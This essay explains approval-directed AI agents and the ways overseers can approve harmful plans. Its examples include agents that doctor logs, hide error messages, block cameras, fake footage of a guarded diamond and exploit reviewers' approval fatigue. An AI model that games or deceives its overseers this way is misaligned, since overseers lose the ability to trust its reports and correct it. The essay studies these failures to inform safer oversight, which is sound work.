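# How approval-directed AI can produce bad plans and dangerous ideas that people approve

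## How an approval-directed agent chooses what to do

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that, at each step, takes the action it predicts a particular person, called the overseer, would rate highest. The overseer's rating, whether actual or hypothetical, is called approval. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which takes the action it predicts will best bring about some outcome.

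Writing on AI risk at the time mostly assumed that machines would be goal-directed. Rohin Shah recalls in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that the texts he read when he entered the field assumed a superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) over the long-term future. Under that assumption, safety means finding the right function, and a nearly right one may leave a very capable machine working against its makers. Christiano suggested that people judge actions instead of outcomes. This has attractions, but an action can earn the top rating and still be a poor plan or carry a harmful idea.

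### The rule

Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, explains the design with two characters. Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the AI. For every action open to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after thinking that action over at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, R_H(a, s) \mid I \,\right]$$

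Here $s$ is the current situation, $A$ is the set of actions available in it, and $a$ is any one of them. $R_H(a, s)$ is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give $a$ if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. $I$ is everything Arthur knows. $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid I\,]$ is the average of the ratings Arthur thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities given $I$. "Arg max" selects the action with the highest average, and $a^*$ is the action Arthur takes.

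Arthur predicts what Hugh would approve, so Hugh doesn't have to review each action himself. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and Christiano describes him relaxing on a beach. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would decide if he spent far longer on each decision than the real Hugh could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once today's AI agents carry out long, complex chains of them, and recommends human decisions at chosen points instead. A good enough predictor of Hugh would avoid that bottleneck, though a bad one would add its own errors to his.

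A predictor needs data, and Christiano's follow-up, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, describes a version that a programmer could write with existing tools. One learning algorithm proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. In the remaining cases, a second algorithm may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge with the help of AI assistants. Training pushes the first algorithm towards proposals that would score well if someone reviewed them. After scoring, the system asks for a new proposal instead of executing the scored one, which matters for tampering.

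### Why Arthur leaves later ratings alone

A goal-directed agent instead picks the action $a$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\,U(h) \mid a\,]$, where $h$ is the whole course of events that follows the action and $U$ is the utility function its designers gave it. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year after the original proposal, Christiano points out that defining $U$ demands a lot. A person who defines the goodness of a future as "how much I would like it on reflection" must be able to reflect on worlds billions of years away and as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers.

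An overseer can judge an AI's action without knowing how it will turn out. In Christiano's example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can steer the AI towards the better choice without knowing where the diamond is. He only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think.

Approval-direction also differs from a scheme that sounds almost identical, in which an agent plans to collect as much approval as possible over time. At time $t$ that planner maximises

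$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots \,\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the rating for the present action, $R_{t+1}$ the rating for the next one, and $\gamma$ a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later ratings count. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present rating remains, and the planner becomes Arthur.

Suppose Arthur has five decisions to make. For the first, it can do honest work, which Hugh would rate 0.6, and then expect 0.6 for each of the other four. Or it can doctor the log that Hugh uses to judge its work. Hugh would rate the doctoring 0.3, but would then rate every later decision 1. A planner that maximizes the sum of all five ratings would doctor the log, because that totals 4.3 and honest work totals 3.0. Arthur considers only the rating of the current decision, so it does the honest work.

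Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", optimizes one step at a time, and any longer foresight comes from an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. An agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present state and ratings but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control them all.

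Another test used a toy grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Agents with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box so they could score twice. The one-step agent pushed in a single box, as its designers intended.

An approval-directed agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action under review. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained this way still gains by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

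Timing brings a further complication, which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, had worked out earlier. Suppose an agent looks only one step ahead, but the rating arrives after the action has taken effect. The agent then maximises

$$\delta(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\, c_{s'} \mid s, a \,\right]$$

where $\delta(s, a)$ is the overseer's true approval of action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $c_{s'}$ is the amount by which that new state inflates the recorded score. If some button adds 10 to whatever number the system records, pressing the button wins, short horizon or not.

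One way to prevent tampering is for the overseer to rate each action before the agent takes it, but this is impractical at scale. The paper's method instead has the overseer rate a second action, which the agent draws independently from the same policy and does not carry out. Any inflation of the ratings then affects good and bad candidates equally, so it favours none of them. In a simulated 3D environment, the standard agents tampered, while the agents with decoupled ratings did not and still performed the task well. The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, but according to the paper, many realistic kinds of tampering do not.

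Later work has narrowed the conditions further. Farquhar and colleagues found that a language model trained one step at a time gamed its reward again when its approval came from playing out the consequences of its actions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, argues that neither short-sightedness nor approval is enough alone, because a short-sighted agent can still stumble on a trick that earns reward immediately, and a far-sighted agent seeking approval can influence its overseer over many steps.

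In his original essay, Christiano considers a version of Arthur that learns from examples, where Hugh sometimes enters the ratings after Arthur has acted. A clever Arthur will realise that "approval" means whatever Hugh eventually types in. Christiano maintains that Arthur still won't manipulate Hugh, because it predicts Hugh's rating and acts on that prediction, without planning to influence the rating. He adds that he wouldn't want to use this version where the stakes are high. That caution looks right, since training on recorded ratings can erase the distinction between predicting a rating and causing it.

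### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur ought to make good chess moves, but the rule has it make moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano says the quality of the decisions therefore can't exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that forces a win in nineteen moves. Hugh, a club player, would see a lost queen and rate the move 0.1, so Arthur plays a different move that Hugh would rate higher.

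When the Go program AlphaGo beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016, its thirty-seventh move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method would struggle to produce such a move, since no overseer would have approved it beforehand. They regard this as a trade-off for the protection the method gives. A system that never learns strategies people can't follow will miss some brilliant ones along with the harmful ones.

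Christiano explains the limit by saying that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both of them. This slightly overstates the rule's protection, because the formula doesn't include Arthur's own opinion of an action. Arthur's ability affects only which actions it can think up and how accurately it predicts Hugh. So if Arthur can tell that a move loses but that Hugh will love it, Arthur plays the move. The minimum limits how good the decisions can get, but doesn't guarantee that they will be that good.

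Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, gives this dependence on Hugh a formal shape. In his model the overseer pays the agent a reward

$$r = \mathbb{E}\left[\, U(H) \mid e_r, a, o \,\right]$$

where $U$ is the designer's utility function, $H$ the history of the world, $a$ the agent's action, $o$ what the overseer observes of the world, and $e_r$ any extra information the overseer has about how to work out the reward. Oesterheld's interest is in puzzle cases where theories of rational choice disagree about what to do. Two theories are then in play, one in the agent's search for reward and one in the overseer's scoring. He shows that the agent's theory settles the behaviour when the overseer scores by looking at the world, and that the overseer's theory settles it when the overseer looks only at the action. Christiano, he notes, considers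 it crucial that the overseer look only at the action. That arrangement puts Hugh's way of judging in charge, flaws included.

Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh would want such an assistant. The imagined Hugh can have more time, more computers, many helpers, and even the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can also advise Hugh to help him become a better overseer. And instead of judging the chess move itself, Hugh can judge Arthur's smaller choices about which lines of play to explore. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second and the imagined Hugh thinks hard about each, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

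### The bridge

Even an overseer who never misjudges an action can produce a reckless agent. In Christiano's example, an agent named Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he believes has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will collapse. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

There is a 99% chance that the bridge is sound, in which case crossing is the best action and earns a rating of 1. Otherwise, crossing earns 0. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying off the bridge. Arthur drives across despite the 1% chance of disaster, even though Hugh would have named the right action in either case. This happens because the rating records only which action was best, not how much worse the other one was.

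Christiano offers two fixes and thinks Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew when making it, so that crossing earns a high mark only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or Hugh can make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a terrible mark for driving onto a failing bridge and a slight deduction for needless caution. For example, crossing a sound bridge or avoiding a failing one could earn 1, crossing a failing one 0, and avoiding a sound one 0.995. With a 1% chance that the bridge fails, avoiding it averages just over 0.995 and crossing it averages 0.99, so Arthur stays off. If Hugh deducted more than about 0.01 for needless caution, Arthur would cross again. Christiano adds that both fixes work better when Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is weighing.

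### The case for the design, and its author's worries

Christiano defends using an agent that can be no wiser than its overseer partly on the grounds that the design commits its builders to very little. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goals might never correct the mistake on its own, and the same is true of one with a bad theory of decision-making, bad starting beliefs, or an odd attitude to infinite quantities. Arthur's design doesn't fix any of these in advance. When something unforeseen comes up, Arthur does what Hugh would most approve of then, which can include repairing its own design or replacing Hugh with a better overseer.

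*Abstract approval-direction* applies the argument to obedience. An agent firmly told to switch off might believe it could serve its user better by staying on, but it switches off if the user would rate switching off more highly. An agent might also calculate that it could learn its user's wishes best by taking the user's brain apart, but it would need little insight to predict that the user would give this a low rating.

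Christiano also claims that the design fails gracefully. He argues that if Hugh were thoroughly apathetic and evaluated proposals only superficially, Arthur would be slack but wouldn't pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Christiano expects that Hugh would soon notice, unless Hugh approved of actions that hid the problem. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to conceal the error.

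This is the weakest part of the case. Careless overseers are no longer hypothetical. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies coding agents that pause for human permission before risky actions, a simpler arrangement than Arthur's but with a real person in Hugh's role. Every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and a reviewer who gets too many starts approving them without really checking. Reviewers also disagree about risk. Across 125 hand-labelled actions, their agreement reached only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A tired overseer approves nearly everything, so the result depends on what the agent proposes. An agent that searches hard for whatever pleases a superficial judge may produce something worse than slack work.

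Christiano listed three large concerns. The first was whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and he was cautiously optimistic that it can. The second was whether a machine can learn what approval is from examples alone, or must already share a vocabulary with its programmers. He was also cautiously optimistic that examples would be enough. The third, which he thought was probably the most important, was whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it. For example, Arthur might pursue accurate prediction as a goal in order to predict Hugh well. Christiano hoped that Hugh's approval could govern Arthur's internal steps too, since an Arthur that reasons only in ways Hugh approves of wouldn't search for actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He guessed that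 whether real systems could work like this would depend on how AI developed.

### Approved, approved on reflection, and good

The formula uses the rating Hugh would give an action after a few hours, but people want Arthur to choose a good action. *Abstract approval-direction* defines a quantity between the two, $V(a)$, as the extent to which the operator would consider action $a$ good "upon reflection".

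The example of the boxes and the diamond shows how all three can differ. Suppose the diamond is in box A, and Hugh, in a hurry, likes the look of that box. With a day to study everything Arthur knows, he would think there was an 80% chance that the diamond was in box B. Taking A is then the action he approves, and taking B is the action he would approve on reflection. Taking B is also the good choice, in the sense of the best bet on the evidence, though taking A would turn out better. But if Arthur's evidence is misleading in a way that more work would have exposed, even the action Hugh would approve after a day's reflection falls short of the best available bet.

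More reflection does not always help, because very long thought may change the thinker. Christiano warns that Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or convince himself that he is living in a simulation. The question put to the imagined Hugh therefore allows him only a few hours, preferably at his own desk on an ordinary day. Training adds a practical limit. *Abstract approval-direction* concedes that if a system learns from human ratings, real people have to do the reflecting, in sessions of perhaps a week with AI help, and it leaves open whether they would end up well enough informed. In practice, then, the agent learns from approval given under particular conditions, and the hope is that those conditions bring it close to the good.

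Hugh may approve of a plan or idea that is actually bad for four reasons. A plan may have a fault that he cannot see, even if Arthur presents it honestly. When Arthur searches through many candidates, it may favour the ones Hugh overrates. Reading an output may also change Hugh's judgement, and Christiano feared that merely looking at an action could distort the verdict on it. Finally, an idea that Hugh approves may spread to other people, whose interests his rating did not cover.

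## Plans with faults the overseer does not see

People can approve a plan that does great harm, even if nobody lies about it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth described such a case in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020).

### The generator and the bomb

Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a far more capable successor to the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. He builds the generator from GPT-N's design, finds that it works as advertised, and shares the plans online, so the world soon has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. GPT-N would have said yes, but it doesn't mention the risk because he doesn't ask. People eventually work out how to do this, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

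The user in this story has a working generator, which is better evidence than most overseers get. But he tests only whether the design does what he wanted, and the danger lies in what else it can do. He also can't undo his decision. Wentworth uses the story to argue against keeping AI safe by allowing it only reversible actions, because nobody can take back information once it is out, and an AI that can't share information can do very little. He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions.

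Whether an approval-directed agent would do better depends on whose ratings it predicts. Suppose Arthur can hand Hugh either the design alone or the design with a paragraph about the bomb. If Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each document, the design alone might get 0.95 and the other 0.6, because the news about the bomb spoils the invention. Arthur then leaves the paragraph out. If Arthur instead predicts the ratings of a Hugh who knows everything Arthur knows, the design alone would get a rating near 0. Christiano's formula describes something close to this better-informed Hugh, but a trained predictor learns from the ratings of real people, who mostly won't know about the bomb. Hugh can help by rewarding unwelcome warnings, but he has to rate designs that include them above designs that seem to need no warning.

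One of several readers who objected to the scenario thought it trivial, since nothing is ever guaranteed to be safe and nobody gives a knife to a baby. Wentworth replied with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear looked identical and sat side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argued that designers who deal with a hazard themselves take a chance once, whereas leaving it to users means taking a chance at every use. The critic answered that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned from mistakes, and could go on falling. That is a fair reply for hazards that leave people able to learn, but it is weaker for a published weapon design, because the first mistake may do too much damage to recover from.

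Another reader called the scenario misuse, because GPT-N did what its user wanted and the trouble came from spreading a dangerous technology. On this view, the remedy is to restrict access. But a small, well-meaning group with exclusive access could forget to ask the same question. A third reader expected a model that imitates human writing to be about as careful as humans are, but then noticed that it could be less careful. If 99% of the people who invented such a generator saw the danger and kept quiet, the remaining 1% would write all the articles on how to build one, and a model that continued such an article would imitate that careless 1%.

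Wentworth's user lacked a fact that he could have learned by asking. Other overseers lack the concepts to judge a plan, can't observe the facts that matter, or have everything they need but don't look closely. These failures need different remedies. More time helps a hurried overseer, but it won't show him what is happening outside the camera's view, and a better camera won't help someone who can't interpret the picture.

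### When the overseer lacks the concepts

An AI like Arthur that designs new materials might come to think in categories that no human chemist has named. It might consider raising one quantity and lowering another, neither of which corresponds to anything Hugh has studied. Arthur may be able to predict Hugh's rating of each step perfectly, but the predictions won't help Arthur choose good steps. If Hugh would give every such step 0.5 because he can't judge it, his ratings can't separate the brilliant steps from the disastrous ones. If he would favour steps described in familiar words, Arthur will choose steps for their wording rather than their likely results.

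Christiano gave an example in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or he can refuse because he doesn't understand the argument and risk "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

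Signing off on a plan and waiting for results gives up foresight approval, though it may sound like an ordinary experiment. The verdict then depends on whatever results the overseer can measure. An accelerator might run well for a year while slowly damaging something that nobody monitors. The garage generator passed this kind of test. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning and relies on results therefore needs to see all the results that matter.

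### When the overseer cannot see the facts

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider cases where the overseer can't see a plan's faults. In their best-known example, which *Consider trying the ELK contest* retells for newcomers, an AI operates complicated traps and other defences to protect a diamond in a vault from robbers, and people check on the diamond through cameras. These people know what a diamond is and what theft is, but a robber, or the AI, might tamper with the cameras.

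Suppose an AI is choosing a plan to protect a diamond. One plan locks the doors and keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time. Another lets a robber take the diamond but leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. An overseer who rates the footage gives the second plan full marks. In the set-up that Christiano and colleagues describe, one model predicts what the cameras will show, and a planning algorithm searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. That search can find the photograph plan without any intent to deceive. The prediction model may, in some sense, represent the fact that the diamond is gone.

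The overseer could ask the model, and its makers could train it to answer questions by rewarding correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two things this training might produce: a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence. As long as the cameras work, both answer that the diamond is there, and both earn the reward. Their answers differ when the cameras mislead, but then the people marking the answers are misled too.

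*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general restriction that developers can't give direct feedback on answers about things hidden from them, so the training objective can't depend directly on those things. What is hidden varies from person to person. The paper's example is Neptune, which most scientists couldn't observe but Johann Galle could once he had his telescope. Sometimes the overseer just needs a better instrument. For other cases, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests studying footage from untampered cameras to find the normal reason why the diamond appears on screen, then testing whether that reason also explains new footage. The test could alert Hugh to the photograph, but he would still have to decide whether an unusual cause is harmful.

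This problem is acute for an approval-directed agent. It needs a model of how the overseer would judge each action before it can choose one, and that model is a human simulator. If Hugh also wants a direct translator, his engineers have to get it some other way.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when people rate behaviour that they see only in part. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. Let $h$ be the whole course of events, $G(h)$ its true value to the overseer, and $O(h)$ the part he observes. From what he observes, he forms a belief $B$ about what may have happened, and values the episode at

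$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{h' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(h))}\left[\, G(h') \,\right]$$

This is the average true value of the courses of events $h'$ that could have produced the observation, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. Standard training pushes the system to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this goes wrong, both by comparison with the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the best policy, it makes the overseer overestimate the results more on average and looks better to him. It shows *overjustification* if it makes him underestimate the results less on average but is actually worse. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the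 hour to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour on details that leave the advisor better informed about the work.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" describes two failures that can occur when overseers see only part of what an AI does. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes its performance look better than it is. In overjustification, it sacrifices performance to make a good impression. The paper proves that at least one of these must occur if the best policy doesn't look best to the overseer and training selects a policy that isn't the best, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. It counts behavior as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the AI intends to deceive.

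Deceptive inflation appears in their example of an agent that installs software for a graphics card while the overseer reads only the log. The agent can add a few characters to its command that discard any error messages. In a made-up case, the installation succeeds 80% of the time. Success is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −2 because people take longer to find it. Not trying is worth 0. On average, installing with errors visible is worth $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and installing with errors hidden is worth $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

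But Hugh can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, since both leave the log empty. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, he values it at $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$. Hiding errors then appears worth $0.8 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0.76$, more than the 0.6 for open installation. Open installation would look better only if Hugh put the chance of a hidden failure above one half.

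The paper's other main example shows why it isn't enough for Hugh to be more suspicious. An agent has to install NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and the installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can install quietly, install with a long log that Hugh dislikes reading, or skip the job. Suppose installation works 90% of the time and Hugh can see when it fails. A quiet success is worth 1, a success with the long log is worth 0.7, and failing or skipping is worth 0. Hugh's trust is the probability he gives to the installation having succeeded when he sees no message.

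| Agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value if trust is 0.5 | Apparent value if trust is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Install with the long log | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Skip the job | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If Hugh has little trust, he gets the unwanted log, and if he has a lot, he gets no package. The quiet installation never looks best to him, even though it always is, because skipping the installation produces the same empty log without the risk of a visible error. Hugh can't correct this by adjusting his general level of trust.

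Lang and colleagues ran small simulations of both examples, and the agent's behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of belief that their theory predicts. They also tried giving the learning algorithm the beliefs that the simulated overseer would form on seeing each log. Ordinary training missed the best action in all four settings they report, while training with this information found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The method needs an accurate account of the overseer's beliefs, which nobody has for real people. Even with a perfect account, if a hidden-error command and an ordinary one produce the same log when they succeed, the algorithm can learn only an average of how Hugh values the two from his ratings.

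Foresight approval would prevent some of this. When Hugh rates the command before it runs, he can see the characters that discard errors, if he knows what they do. Foresight approval wouldn't help when Hugh is missing a fact about the world rather than about the action. If Arthur knows that a disk is about to fail and Hugh doesn't, a plan to store the only copy of the accounts on it will look fine to Hugh.

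### When the overseer does not look closely

People also approve faulty plans when the fault is visible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks. For each task, a language-model agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The plans for setting an alarm, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were sound, but those for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair had faults.

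In the currency task, the user wanted to make two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it would miss one of them. A tutorial had taught participants how to format the plans, and those who were allowed to edit could reread the instructions in the interface.

The researchers divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plans and whether they could intervene while the agent carried them out. Each participant then said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted an answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a faulty one. Across the groups, 75% to 97% of the answers about sound plans were well calibrated, compared with 3% to 27% of the answers about faulty plans.

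The groups that couldn't edit the plans give the cleanest comparison, because everyone in them judged the same text. On average across the results He and colleagues report for those groups, about 87% of participants trusted the sound plans and about 87% trusted the faulty ones, so it was almost impossible to tell from their trust which plans would work. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." Participants had reason to check the three faulty plans more closely, since all three were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier.

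Asking people to improve the plans didn't solve the problem, and overseers who can't tell good plans from bad can also make good ones worse. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Their edits raised the currency plan from 2 to an average of about 2.3 on a five-point quality scale, and the correct completion rate for that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But the edits lowered the quality of all three sound plans from a perfect 5, to 4.3 in one group.

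The experiment has limits. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by today's standards. Participants had a bonus of five pence at stake for each good plan or correct result, but none of their own money. Some may have seen the combined step and not realised that it mattered. A stronger agent would make fewer such mistakes, but people reading its plans would be no better at finding the ones that remained.

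More recent figures come from people using Claude Code at work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports company data showing that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

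A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97, and Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably routine. The share of dangerous commands that people block is a more useful measure. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to a Hyrax blog post that relays Anthropic's results. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%.

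Anthropic used its data to argue for replacing manual review with its own product, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the fall over a session fits *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which describes reviewers' attention as limited. An agent that learned how these reviewers decide late in a session would predict that they approve about 19 out of 20 dangerous commands.

According to Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. This suggests that they read a plan for their own project more carefully than one of many requests to run a command, and probably more carefully than the people in He and colleagues' experiment read plans involving someone else's credit card. It doesn't show that developers judge plans well, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds rather than finding a fault.

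### Refusing whatever one does not understand

Hugh could give a low rating to any action he doesn't understand. Arthur would predict the low rating and propose something else. This needs no new technology, and Hugh would not need to approve physics he can't follow.

Refusing every proposal that Hugh can't follow also removes a lot of useful work. People rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Suppose Arthur has 100 proposals that Hugh can't follow, of which 95 would each do one unit of good and five would each do $D$ units of harm. Approving them all yields $95 - 5D$ and refusing them all yields nothing, so refusal is better only if $D$ is greater than 19. $D$ is probably lower than that for small changes to a website and certainly higher for publishing the generator plans. Hugh therefore needs to know how much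 harm a proposal could do, which he may not know if he doesn't understand the proposal.

A laboratory that rejects every accelerator design its physicists can't follow may lose to one that builds such designs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano describes competitive pressure as, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem at all, because people who could go slowly would wait until they understood. But he then guesses that without this pressure the problem might still be a third as large, because most people want better things soon anyway.

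A strict overseer can still miss faults. Every action has some consequences that Hugh foresees and others that he doesn't, so when he says he understands an action, he can only mean the parts he has thought about. Wentworth's user understood his generator well enough to build it and didn't know that he was missing anything, so a rule against approving what he didn't understand would not have stopped him from approving the design. The people who trusted a plan with two transactions in one step presumably thought they understood it too.

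Hugh might relax the rule to also accept kinds of actions that have worked before, which would let him keep the aspirin. But this relies on his record of what worked, and if hidden failures don't show up in the logs, commands that hide failures will be recorded as successes.

Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, proposes that an AI should ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, and that pressing "Okay" shouldn't be enough. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI might have to teach the necessary background and even set a quiz. AI assistants could also help the person understand the proposal by criticising or debating it. Schulman calls his own idea deeply flawed. It would slow everything down, so people would push to drop it, and regulators might extend it until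 AI could no longer do things it should be able to do.

A quiz also tests only what the lesson covered, and Wentworth's user would have passed one on fusion. A reader of his post suggested a stronger condition, that the AI keep talking to the user until it believes he understands what the request would lead to, and only then help. In the generator case, the AI would have to bring up bombs itself, so the user would no longer need to think of the right question. But the AI would need its own idea of which consequences he would care about.

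## Why picking the most approved plan picks out the overseer's mistakes

Arthur picks the plan that Hugh rates highest, and a plan can get a high rating because it is good or because Hugh overrates it. Picking by rating therefore favours overrated plans as well as good ones, so Arthur runs into Hugh's mistakes more often than it would by choosing at random. When Hugh's judgement is poor, most of the plans Arthur picks are overrated.

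### One winner from a thousand plans

A small model shows how strong the effect is. Each plan has a true value $V$, and Hugh rates it $R = V + E$, where $E$ is his error. Ratings can be any number, not just 0 to 1. $V$ and $E$ both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero, and they are independent, so good and bad plans are equally likely to be overrated. The standard deviation is 1 for $V$ and 3 for $E$, so Hugh is a poor judge.

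The variances add up to $1 + 9 = 10$, so the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning plan's rating therefore averages $3.24 \times 3.16$, or about 10.25. For normal variables, the expected true value of a plan with rating $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,V \mid R = r\,] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\; r = \frac{r}{10}$$

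Arthur picks the winner by its rating alone, so the formula holds for the winner too. The winner's expected true value is about 1.0, and the other 9.2 points of its rating are error. With perfect ratings, Arthur would have found a plan worth 3.2.

| Plans searched | Winner's average rating | Part that is true value | Part that is error | True value if ratings were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
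| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 4.9 |

The winner is still better than an average plan, which is worth 0, and a wider search helps a little. But searching a million plans instead of ten adds about 1 point of value and more than 9 points of error. This error matters most when Hugh has to decide whether to act at all. If carrying out any plan takes away 3 points of value, the top-rated plan of 1,000 looks like a gain of about 7 points but on average brings a loss of about 2.

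Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and the standard remedy is to shrink each rating towards the average before using it. Here Hugh would divide every rating by 10. The same plan would still rank first, but he would see that it isn't worth 3 points.

Shrinking can also change which plan wins, if some ratings are noisier than others. Suppose Hugh judges 500 familiar plans with an error of standard deviation 0.5 and 500 strange ones with an error that is still 3. The best familiar plan gets a rating of about 3.4 and is worth about 2.7. The best strange plan gets about 9.6 and is worth about 1.0. The raw ratings almost always favour the strange plan, but the shrunken ones favour the familiar plan. However, Hugh has to know how badly he judges strange plans to shrink their ratings correctly, and a wide search will also find the plans for which he misjudges his own error.

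Hugh's errors are often related to how good a plan is, and the model's assumption that they aren't is optimistic. Suppose the 3-point spread comes from shortcuts, and each point of benefit that Hugh sees from a shortcut comes with two points of damage that he doesn't see. The plan he approves of most out of 1,000 then has an expected value of $1.0 - 9.2$, or about −8, and searching through more plans lowers it further. The plan that left a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera was a shortcut of this kind.

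### When errors have long tails

Normal distributions have thin tails. An error of ten standard deviations is so rare that even a search through a million plans won't find one. Errors in real judgement may not be normally distributed, though. Hugh could judge nearly everything well and still be wildly wrong about a few plans that happen to hit a blind spot.

If the true values stay as before but the chance of an error larger than $x$, in either direction, is $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of at least 1, then half the errors are smaller than about 1.4. This makes Hugh a better judge of an ordinary plan than he was before, but he overrates one plan in 200 by 10 or more, and one in 20,000 by 100 or more.

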